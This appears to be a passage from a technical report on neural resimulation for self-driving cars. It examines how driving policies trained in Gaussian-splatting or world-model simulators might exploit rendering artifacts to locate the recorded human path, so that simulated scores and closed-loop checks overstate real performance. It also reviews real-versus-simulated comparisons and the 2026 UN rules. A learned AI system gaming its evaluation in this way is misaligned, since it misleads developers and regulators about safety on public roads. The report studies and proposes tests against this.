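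They countered it by limiting how much information the policy's image features could carry. During training they added random noise to the features, so that each could carry at most ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits, where SNR is its signal-to-noise ratio. They set the noise so that the total was about 700 bits, and they kept the feature extractor frozen while the rest of the policy trained in simulation. But encoding the sideways distance from the recorded path, as a value between −4 and 4 m in steps of 10 cm, takes less than 7 bits. The limit can work only if the extractor fills most of its 700 bits with more useful information, such as the position of lane lines and the car ahead.

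The company also built a simulator that generates frames with a learned world model instead of warping recorded ones. The model generates each frame from the last two seconds of images, the car's positions, and some images from later in the recorded drive. This removes the reprojection artifacts but may introduce others. When the researchers commanded a sideways move of 0.5 m, the generated images showed a smaller one. The later images could also affect the generated frames in ways that reveal what is about to happen, and a policy might learn to use those hints. In one example, a generated traffic light turned green to agree with the recording. Goff and colleagues do not report a test of whether policies do this.

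Researchers compared policies trained in two simulators with one trained only on recorded drives. Some tests took place in MetaDrive, a conventional graphics simulator.

| Test | Recorded drives only | Reprojection simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive: returns to a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| MetaDrive: completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
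| Path error on recorded drives (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

MetaDrive renders its roads from scratch, so its images contain no reprojection artifacts and no trace of a human's path. The policy trained in the reprojection simulator still returned to its lane every time, so it must have learned to use the road itself. We can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the policy never relied on artifacts alone, because there is no result for the same policy without the information limit.

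The company also deployed both simulator-trained policies in openpilot, its driver-assistance software. In data from 500 users over about two months, the system was active for 48.1% of the distance with the reprojection policy and 52.5% with the world-model policy. These figures suggest drivers found both useful, but they don't measure safety, because drivers chose when to switch the system on.

### A policy that worked on a real car

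Training on reprojected images does not inevitably produce a policy that fails on the road. Wang, Amini and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation*, used approximate depth to reproject recorded images and trained policies by reinforcement learning. Part of the reward was

$$R=1-\left(\frac{q}{Z}\right)^2$$

where q is the car's sideways distance from the recorded path and Z is the distance at which the run ended. The reward thus depended directly on the quantity that the artifacts can reveal.

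The researchers then put the policy in a full-size car and had it pass a stationary or moving vehicle on a test track not in the training data. In 63 trials at about 15 km/h, the safety driver intervened three times. A real camera produces no reprojection artifacts, so the policy must have learned to steer by the road and the vehicle ahead. It may still have used artifacts in simulation, but the researchers didn't check.

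The task may have helped, because the policy had to move around the other vehicle to overtake it, so the position with the cleanest image was not always the best one. The lane-keeping networks had no such reason to leave the recorded path.

### What carries over to Gaussian scenes

The PilotNet and comma.ai results do not show that a policy can exploit NeRF or Gaussian scenes. Rendering errors in those scenes also grow with distance from the recorded path, so the same information may be available to a policy, but it would be harder to extract. Flat-world warping follows one rule in every image, so a given lean always means the same shift. Gaussian scenes have no such rule, so a policy would have to rely on rougher cues, such as the amount of blur or the number of gaps.

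Warping also leaves the frame unchanged at the recorded position, so an undistorted image shows that the car is exactly on the human driver's path. Gaussian renderings contain errors on that path too, though usually fewer than to the side of it.

Other differences make exploitation more likely. Policies are now far larger than PilotNet, and some train directly on the simulated score, so they can discover any behaviour that raises it. We therefore can't infer from the older cases how large the effect would be in a Gaussian scene.

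### Reinforcement learning in Gaussian scenes

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the first system to train an end-to-end driving policy by reinforcement learning in Gaussian scenes. They selected 4,305 clips with dense traffic and a high risk of collision from 2,000 hours of human driving and fitted a scene to each. They used 3,968 scenes for training and the other 337 for testing. The policy first learned from real drives. It then drove through the scenes among log-replay actors, with penalties for hitting anything and for straying too far from the human driver's path or heading.

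In the 337 test scenes, the collision rate was 22.9% (77 collisions) after imitation alone and 8.9% (30 collisions) after reinforcement learning mixed with imitation.

The training set-up may have encouraged the policy to use artifacts. Each run ended as soon as the car hit something or strayed too far from the human driver's path, because the renderings typically became noisy after that. This kept the worst images out of training, but the images probably still tended to get worse shortly before a penalty for straying. A policy that steered towards a cleaner picture could therefore avoid some of those penalties. Another training term pushed the steering to the right whenever the car strayed too far left, and vice versa, so the correct response also depended on which side of the human's path the car was on.

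The policy's distance from the human's path suggests that it didn't simply learn to follow the human. The distance averaged 0.24 m after imitation alone, 0.26 m with the best mixture, and 0.35 m with reinforcement learning alone. If the policy had been using artifacts to return to the recorded path, this distance should have fallen. But the measurement stopped at the first collision or large deviation, so policies that lasted longer had more time to drift.

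The lower collision rate also doesn't show whether the policy learned to exploit the simulation. The researchers built the training and test scenes in the same way and used replayed traffic in both, so an exploit learned in training would also work in the test. They report no road tests, but they list weak rendering of pedestrians, unobserved views and low light among the system's limitations.

In 2026 NVIDIA released *AlpaGym*, a general tool for this kind of training. It runs a policy in AlpaSim, scores the drives and updates the policy from the scores. It currently supports Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters. An example reward from NVIDIA gives progress a weight of 1, a collision −10, leaving the road −5, and distance from the recorded path −0.01. The weight on distance is so small that the policy would gain little by using artifacts just to stay near the human's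 path. It could gain much more if staying near that path also prevented collisions, as it often does with replayed traffic.

NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* also announced a learned traffic model for AlpaGym. The vehicles it controls respond to the tested car, which should make copying the human driver's position and timing less rewarding. NVIDIA's instructions tell developers to inspect videos of the drives and to evaluate the trained policy in AlpaSim scenes kept out of training, but they don't include a test for artifact exploitation. These scenes would show whether a policy had memorised particular streets, but a policy that exploited AlpaSim's artifacts could do well in them too.

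### Lao Siji

NVIDIA also set up a public AlpaSim challenge, which measures how long a policy can drive in reconstructed scenes without causing an incident. A team from Southeast University in Nanjing took third place with a modified version of openpilot. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team made it and, unusually, how much each part contributed.

They kept openpilot's vision encoder frozen and trained only about 5% of the parameters, mainly the layers that turn image features into a plan. They also added an input for the route, because the original model couldn't turn at junctions. Their own tests used 433 AlpaSim scenes that were not in the training set. A drive scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least 4 m from the route corridor. Otherwise, the score depended on how far the car got compared with the human driver. All other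 road users repeated their logged movements.

The average score rose from 0.377 for the original model to 0.766 after training on human driving logs, then to 0.907 after the policy also learned from its own drives in AlpaSim. Those drives added 0.142, about a quarter of the total rise, so whatever the policy learned by driving in the simulator can explain only that part.

However, part of the earlier training may have had the PilotNet problem. It included 70,000 frames seen from a viewpoint that was turned or shifted up to 1 m to the side, and the target was the path the human had driven. If these frames were warped or rendered versions of the recorded ones, any artifacts in them could have predicted the target, as in PilotNet's training images.

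In the closed-loop stage, the policy drove through the scenes while a program with access to the map supplied corrections. The program planned a path back to the centre of the lane, shifted by up to 0.5 m to match the human driver's sideways offset. This target is closer to PilotNet's original one than to its remedy, because it still depends on where in the lane the human drove. An artifact that revealed the human's path would therefore help the policy predict the target. When the team left these corrections out of the final training, the score fell by 0.117.

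Much of the gain probably reflects real skill. The score improved most at turns, rising by 0.30 for left turns and 0.38 for right turns. The car left its route at a turn in 3 scenes, down from 21. A real car needs to turn at junctions, and the original model lacked this skill.

To avoid the car ahead, the policy relies on a separate rule that limits its speed using openpilot's original estimate of the vehicle in front. It didn't learn to do this by training in the simulator. Without the rule, the number of scenes with an at-fault front collision rose from 15 to 76. Neither the closed-loop rounds nor any change to the training samples had much effect on these collisions, so there is little sign that the policy learned to exploit the timing of replayed traffic.

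### What transfer to another simulator can rule out

Gao, Liu and colleagues next ran the policy in two other simulators, HUGSIM and Odyssey, without further training. The table compares its scores with those of the original openpilot model and two other planners: WA-JEPA, which had never trained in AlpaSim, and py123d_garage, which had. Higher scores are better, and each simulator has its own scale.

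| Policy | Trained in AlpaSim | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot, original | No | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |
| WA-JEPA | No | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| py123d_garage | Yes | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | Yes | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |

Lao Siji improved greatly on the original model in both simulators, so its gains don't depend entirely on features unique to AlpaSim, such as a quirk in how NuRec renders the sky. They could still depend on a cue that the simulators share, since HUGSIM also uses Gaussian splatting and all three simulators rebuild their scenes from recorded drives. For example, a policy that had learned to steer towards the cleaner picture might benefit in all three.

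Following the human's recorded path is less useful in HUGSIM, because its inserted and aggressive vehicles can make that path unsafe. A policy that did only this would do poorly there, so Lao Siji's result is some evidence that it does more than follow the recorded path.

However, Lao Siji scored almost three times as much as WA-JEPA in AlpaSim, while the two were level in HUGSIM, so much of Lao Siji's advantage was specific to AlpaSim. It could have come from familiarity with AlpaSim's cameras, routes or scoring rules, or from exploiting its artifacts, but we can't tell which from these scores. Gao, Liu and colleagues themselves say that the low scores of planners new to AlpaSim reflect the change of domain as much as the planner.

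Odyssey is a weaker test of transfer because 68 of its 100 routes come from logs that the team had used in one round of closed-loop training. Relative to the other planners, Lao Siji did only 1.4 points better on those routes than on the other 32. The uncertainty was about 13 points either way, so training on those logs could still have given it a substantial advantage.

The policy also improved from 80.5 to 88.7 on NAVSIM, which uses real camera frames, so rendering artifacts can't have helped it there. But NAVSIM scores single plans made from the human's position, so it doesn't test how the car recovers after straying, where artifacts would help most. The team had also trained on frames from NAVSIM's training set.

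A simulator like MetaDrive provides a cleaner test than a second set of Gaussian scenes built from the same logs, such as the one in *Instant NuRec*, because it has no recorded path for the policy to detect. If a policy does well in MetaDrive, it can navigate without clues to that path. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the policy might only be unused to computer graphics.

### Comparing the safeguards

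Developers can try to make artifacts useless as a cue. The PilotNet team did this by changing the training target to lane-centre labels. They also recorded with several cameras, typically three, at different positions on the car and chose among them at random. The same simulated view could then come from a camera to its left or right, with different distortions each time. Bojarski and colleagues don't report how much the extra cameras helped on their own.

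In Gaussian scenes, a developer could get a similar effect by recording a street from several lanes, fitting a separate scene to each drive, and choosing one at random for each training run. The cleanest images would then no longer mark the correct path. It would take less work to add blur and gaps at random to views near the recorded path, which would make image quality a weaker clue to position, but the policy would then train on worse images.

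A frozen encoder limits what the policy can learn to detect. Openpilot's encoder was trained on large amounts of real driving, and Lao Siji's training could not adapt it to detect AlpaSim's artifacts. But artifacts can still affect the encoder's output, just as they changed the detections of models trained only on real images in the tests by Lindström and colleagues. The encoder produces 32 × 512 = 16,384 numbers for each pair of frames, and the layers above it can learn to use any trace of an artifact in them. RAD had less of this protection because, although the parts that detect lanes and vehicles were frozen, training continued to change a separate image encoder that feeds the planner directly.

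Mixing real driving data into training does more to keep a policy driving well on the road than to keep its simulation score accurate. In RAD's best version, one training step in five used real drives, and much of Lao Siji's training data also came from human logs. The simple policy described earlier steers by −0.5y + wr, where y is the distance from the lane centre and r is a feature that is zero on real images. Real images provide no training signal to reduce w, because wr is zero on them whatever the value of w. They do keep the policy steering by y, so it can still drive when the artifact is absent. The policy could therefore drive acceptably on the road and still score too well in simulation.

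Training on real recordings gives only partial protection on the road, because they seldom show the car far from a sensible path. The policy therefore learns how to recover mostly by training on simulated images. If it learned to rely on artifacts in those images, ordinary real frames would do little to correct it.

Testing a policy with a renderer kept out of training can reveal exploitation after the fact, but doesn't prevent it. The test is most informative when the new renderer changes the cue the policy may be exploiting. A second Gaussian renderer would reveal dependence on one program's quirks, but only imagery without a recorded path, or from a different one, would reveal dependence on cues that leak the path.

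PilotNet's test with two drives does the latter and would need little change for Gaussian scenes. A developer would drive a road once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, fit a scene to each drive, run the same policy through both, and compute its MAPA score. The developer wouldn't need to know which artifact the policy was using. The policy would need to be given the same starting position and route in both scenes. Some simulators take the route from the recorded drive, as with the target points that py123d_garage receives, and a policy could then follow the human to the left or right without using the images. Nobody seems to have published a MAPA score for a policy trained in Gaussian scenes.

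## Comparisons with real drives and their use in safety cases

The most direct way to check a resimulation is to run the same driving software on a real street and in a reconstruction of it, then compare the two drives. A simulator can miss real failures, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* calls false confidence, or produce failures that wouldn't happen on the road, which it calls false alarms. Few published studies compare real and simulated drives for scenes rebuilt with NeRF or Gaussian splatting, and those studies are small.

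### Three runs on a street in Munich

*Cam2Sim* compares real and resimulated drives on the same street. A Volkswagen research car drove 450 metres of a residential street with three bends, no lane markings and parked cars that narrowed the roadway. DAVE-2, a neural network that computes a steering command from front-camera images, steered the car while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The researchers rebuilt the street in simulation from a recording made by the car and let the same network drive there. The network made three runs on the real street, three with images from Gaussian splatting and three with images from CARLA's game engine.

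The car completed all three real runs and all three runs with splatted images. With CARLA's own images, it failed every time after 20% to 23% of the route, twice by leaving the road and once by hitting another car. A tester who had used only the CARLA images would have wrongly predicted that the car would fail in the real runs.

The real and splatted paths matched less well than the completion rates. The Fréchet distance between the paths, which measures how far apart they are at their worst point when both are followed in order, was 2.22 m. In the splatted runs, 67.3% of the car's positions lay outside the corridor that the researchers used for comparison, by an average of 0.49 m. The car strayed from its real path, but mostly by well under a lane's width.

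Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs. The researchers used the three real runs as the reference, with a distance of zero, and don't report how much those runs differed from one another. Three successes out of three are also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails half the time would still complete three runs in a row one time in eight.

The network steered more smoothly in the reconstruction, with an average jitter of 0.867 radians per second compared with 1.167 on the road. This could be because the rendered images lack camera noise or because the simulated car responds more evenly than the real one. *Cam2Sim* doesn't yet reconstruct moving road users, so the comparison doesn't cover incompletely reconstructed vehicles or replayed traffic.

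### Parking in rebuilt car parks

In *REAP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in Gaussian scenes to train a policy that parks a car from its surround-view cameras. They then tested it on a real car in four car parks and in a mechanical parking slot that left about 10 cm on each side. They chose starting positions and target spaces at random in both the simulation and the real tests, and compared the success rates without pairing individual drives.

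In ordinary spaces, the policy succeeded in 83.5% of 200 simulated attempts and 75% of 80 real ones. In the mechanical slot, it succeeded in 70% of 200 simulated attempts and 55% of 20 real ones. The researchers call these results broadly consistent, but there were too few real tests to establish close agreement. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the drop in success rate from simulation to reality runs from about −2 to 19 percentage points in ordinary spaces and from −8 to 38 in the mechanical slot.

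The policy also failed in different ways on the real car than in simulation. In the mechanical slot, the real car ran out of time in 4 of 20 attempts, compared with 1.5% of attempts in simulation. If the real rate were also 1.5%, four or more timeouts would occur in only about one in 5,000 series of 20 attempts. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute most of the real car's drop in performance to control errors that their simulator doesn't fully model.

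They also trained the policy in three kinds of simulator and tested each version on the real car 20 times in ordinary spaces:

| Images used in training | Success in simulation | Success on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 79.5% | 0% |
| Textured mesh from scans | 76.0% | 45% |
| Gaussian splatting from the same scans | 82.5% | 70% |

The three versions did almost equally well in simulation, but their real success rates ranged from 0% to 70%, which a developer could not have predicted from the simulated scores alone. The mesh and splatting can be compared more directly with each other than with CARLA, because both came from the same scans, while the CARLA scenes were only garage-like. The results don't show whether the weaker versions had exploited something in their simulators or failed to interpret real images.

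REAP's scenes come from handheld scans of each place, not from driving logs. The scans cover a wider range of viewpoints than a passing car would record, and they contain no recorded driving path for the car to leave or the policy to detect. The study supports training in Gaussian scenes, but it can't show how much a scene rebuilt from a single drive degrades when the car moves one lane over.

A robot study at the University of Alicante has the same limit on what it compares. Olivas, Muñoz-Bañón and Torres (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer by Hybrid Gaussian Splatting and Geometric Reconstruction for Autonomous Driving*, combined a lidar mesh with splatted images, trained a network by imitation in the resulting simulation, and deployed it on a real robot. Across 3.5 km of driving in total, models trained only in simulation performed about as well as models trained on real data. The study compares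 two sources of training data, with both kinds of model driving in the real world, so it doesn't measure how closely a model's simulated drive matches its real drive, on the recorded path or away from it.

### What the companies report

Waabi reports the highest agreement between simulated and real drives. The University of Toronto's *Waabi develops realism metric to gauge reliability of autonomous vehicle simulators* describes how the company recreates real scenarios in its simulator and measures how far the vehicle's simulated trajectory differs from its real one. Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, puts the agreement at 99.7%, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). The claim is based on the company's own tests.

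The meaning of Waabi's 99.7% figure depends on how the company converts distances into a percentage. If it divided the position error by the distance driven, for example, 99.7% would mean an error of 30 cm after 100 m and 1.5 m after 500 m. An error of 30 cm might not matter on a wide road, but 1.5 m could put the car in another lane.

Waabi makes a good case for comparing each real drive with its simulated counterpart. Other developers compare overall statistics, such as how often the car brakes hard in simulation and on the road. But these totals can match even when the individual results differ, as with the detector that found a different half of the parked cars in each image. A car may brake hard in 2% of scenarios both in simulation and on the road, but not in the same scenarios.

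Showing the same behaviour in simulation and reality across enough situations doesn't prove that the two don't differ, although Urtasun told Tech Brew (2025) that it basically does. A car can move the same way in both even if the sensor data are distinguishable, as the corner-pixel example showed. Developers also want simulation most for situations too dangerous to stage with a real car, so those situations are likely to have the fewest paired tests. And a result for one version of the software may not hold for the next, especially if the next version trained in the simulator.

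Other companies publish less. Axios reports that Waymo cites internal benchmarks for its simulator's realism but gives no comparable score. NVIDIA doesn't seem to have published any comparison between AlpaSim runs and real drives by the same policy. The AlpaSim challenge ranks entries by a Policy Capability Score, which *Lao Siji* (Gao et al.) describes as an estimate from item-response theory, a statistical method developed for scoring exams. Such a score can rank policies against one another, but it doesn't compare their simulated driving with real drives. Openpilot would be convenient for such a comparison because it already runs in ordinary cars.

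### Why Li Auto's check can reward the wrong policy

Li Auto tests each new version of its reconstruction software in two stages, according to its guide with NVIDIA. It first replays the recorded path in the new scene and compares the images with earlier ones to find flicker, colour errors and other faults. It then runs the closed-loop check described in the first section and treats a large divergence from the recorded path as a sign of a gap.

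That conclusion is most reliable when the same software drove the original car. If a human or an earlier version drove it, the paths may differ because the drivers differ. More seriously, a policy that tends to follow the recorded path in simulation would pass the check more easily than one that drove as it would on the road.

Let h be the recorded car's distance from the lane centre, and p the distance at which the tested policy would drive on the real road. Suppose that artifacts pull the policy towards the recorded path with a weight w, between 0 and 1. Its distance from the lane centre in simulation is then

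$$y=w\,h+(1-w)\,p$$

Li Auto's check measures the difference between y and h. The real gap is the difference between y and p:

$$|y-h|=(1-w)\,|p-h|,\qquad |y-p|=w\,|p-h|$$

Suppose the recorded car drove 0.4 m to the left of where the policy would drive on the road. If the policy ignores the artifacts (w = 0), it drives as it would on the road, but the check measures a divergence of 0.4 m. If it follows them completely (w = 1), agreement is perfect, although the policy is 0.4 m from where it would really drive. The PilotNet networks that followed the human's position in resimulation fell between these two cases, and their result would have improved if they had depended more on the artifacts.

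A paired test can have the same blind spot. If the policy itself drove the recorded car, p equals h, and both differences are zero for any w. The scene was built from the path the policy is supposed to reproduce, so a policy that follows the artifacts takes the same path as one that follows the road.

A tester can avoid this by using two real drives. The policy drives the road once, and a second car records the same road from half a metre to the side or from the next lane. The tester rebuilds the scene from the second recording, starts the policy from its original position, and compares the resimulated path with the policy's real path. The difference is now w|p − h|, so dependence on the recording would appear as a gap between the two paths. The test would also cover views away from the recorded path, which Li Auto's check does not when the paths match closely.

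Li Auto prefers reconstructions that better reproduce closed-loop behaviour to those that only improve PSNR on the original views. This is reasonable, because PSNR is a poor guide to what a driving system detects. But some artifacts make a policy steer back to the recorded path more strongly than it would on the road, and a company that selects reconstructions for close agreement with that path could keep those artifacts.

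Li Auto groups similar events, such as unprotected left turns at complex junctions or cut-ins above 80 km/h, and calculates how consistently the simulation reproduces each group, rather than relying on single clips. This shows where the simulator is weak and makes the results less noisy. The company also tries to reproduce each sensor's frame rate and noise and to process images as the car does, which would remove some of the traces a classifier could use to detect the simulation. Li Auto has not published reproduction rates for any group, so outsiders can't judge how well these measures work.

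### Four million evaluations a day

Companies test in simulation on a far larger scale than the published comparisons do. NVIDIA reports 4 million clip evaluations a day and 200,000 safety-critical assessments a week. Li Auto says its general driving set holds 400,000 clips. It balances this set to resemble everyday driving while giving extra weight to rare events, and it uses the real distance between driver interventions as a benchmark for building its library. These steps help Li Auto choose the right situations to test, but they don't show that the simulator reproduces each one correctly.

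More runs reduce random error, but not an error that all the runs share. Suppose a driving system would fail in 0.1% of clips on real roads, but a flaw in the renderer prevents one in three of those failures from appearing in simulation. The simulated rate would be 0.067%. With 4 million independent runs, the statistical uncertainty would be only about ±0.003 percentage points, so the estimate would be precise but a third too low. Correcting it would require real drives, and the published splatting comparison in Munich includes only three.

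### What the new UN rules require

Manufacturers increasingly need simulation for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Road testing alone would take too long. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* notes that hundreds of millions of kilometres would be needed to show statistically that a system's fatality rate is comparable to human drivers', and a software change can require new evidence.

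In June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulators adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. One is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries can bring into their own law (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). The other is UN Regulation 185, which covers the approval of cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles with automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026, a site that tracks vehicle rules). Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026).

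The draft global regulation combines virtual tests, track tests and real driving. It also requires an organised process for managing safety, a full safety case, and monitoring after the vehicle enters service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary. A proposed amendment of 10 June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require the manufacturer to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

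A useful statement of scope for a resimulator would specify how far the car may stray from the recorded path, in which light and weather, and with what kinds of traffic. To claim a scope of "within 4 m of the recorded path", a manufacturer would need evidence from that distance, which paired frames from the recorded path can't provide.

The rules leave much of this judgement to the manufacturer and the assessor. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said at the UN forum's March session that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). That draft guidance covers frameworks for simulation credibility, but it isn't final. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for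 Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Until the forum adopts it, assessors have no agreed official reading of what makes a simulator credible.

Authorities can also run their own confirmatory tests. According to a GlobalAutoRegs entry from April 2026, a European Commission proposal to explain this part of the draft states that these tests may be virtual but should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. If an authority runs them in the manufacturer's simulator, a policy that exploits the simulator's artifacts could pass them too. Track and road tests have no rendering artifacts to exploit.

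The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which the European Commission set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) and amended in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems that leave a person responsible for the driving, has an annex of principles for assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains. China's representative told the UN working group that her country was preparing more detailed provisions based on the global draft, and Sandhu and colleagues expect Canada to update its vehicle safety standards in the coming years.

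### Whether anyone has to ask if the system can tell

Neither UN News nor GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the drafts mention a test of whether the driving system can recognise the simulation. An assessor could still raise the question under the proposed duty to identify a toolchain's limitations, because a simulator is limited as a test of a policy if that policy can find the recorded path from rendering errors.

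This duty concerns the toolchain, but the gap also depends on the software under test: BEVFormer and FCOS3D had very different losses on the same renderings. Evidence that a simulator was credible for last year's driving system may therefore not apply to this year's, particularly if the developer trained the new one in that simulator. A manufacturer could deal with this by repeating a set of paired real and resimulated drives for each major software version, with scenes built from a different car's path.

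Monitoring after release could reveal an error that the safety case missed. Suppose the simulations predict one serious collision per million kilometres, but the true rate is three. After 2 million kilometres, the manufacturer would expect two collisions but would typically record about six. If the prediction were right, six or more would occur less than 2% of the time. The discrepancy would therefore probably prompt an investigation, but only after the collisions had happened on public roads.
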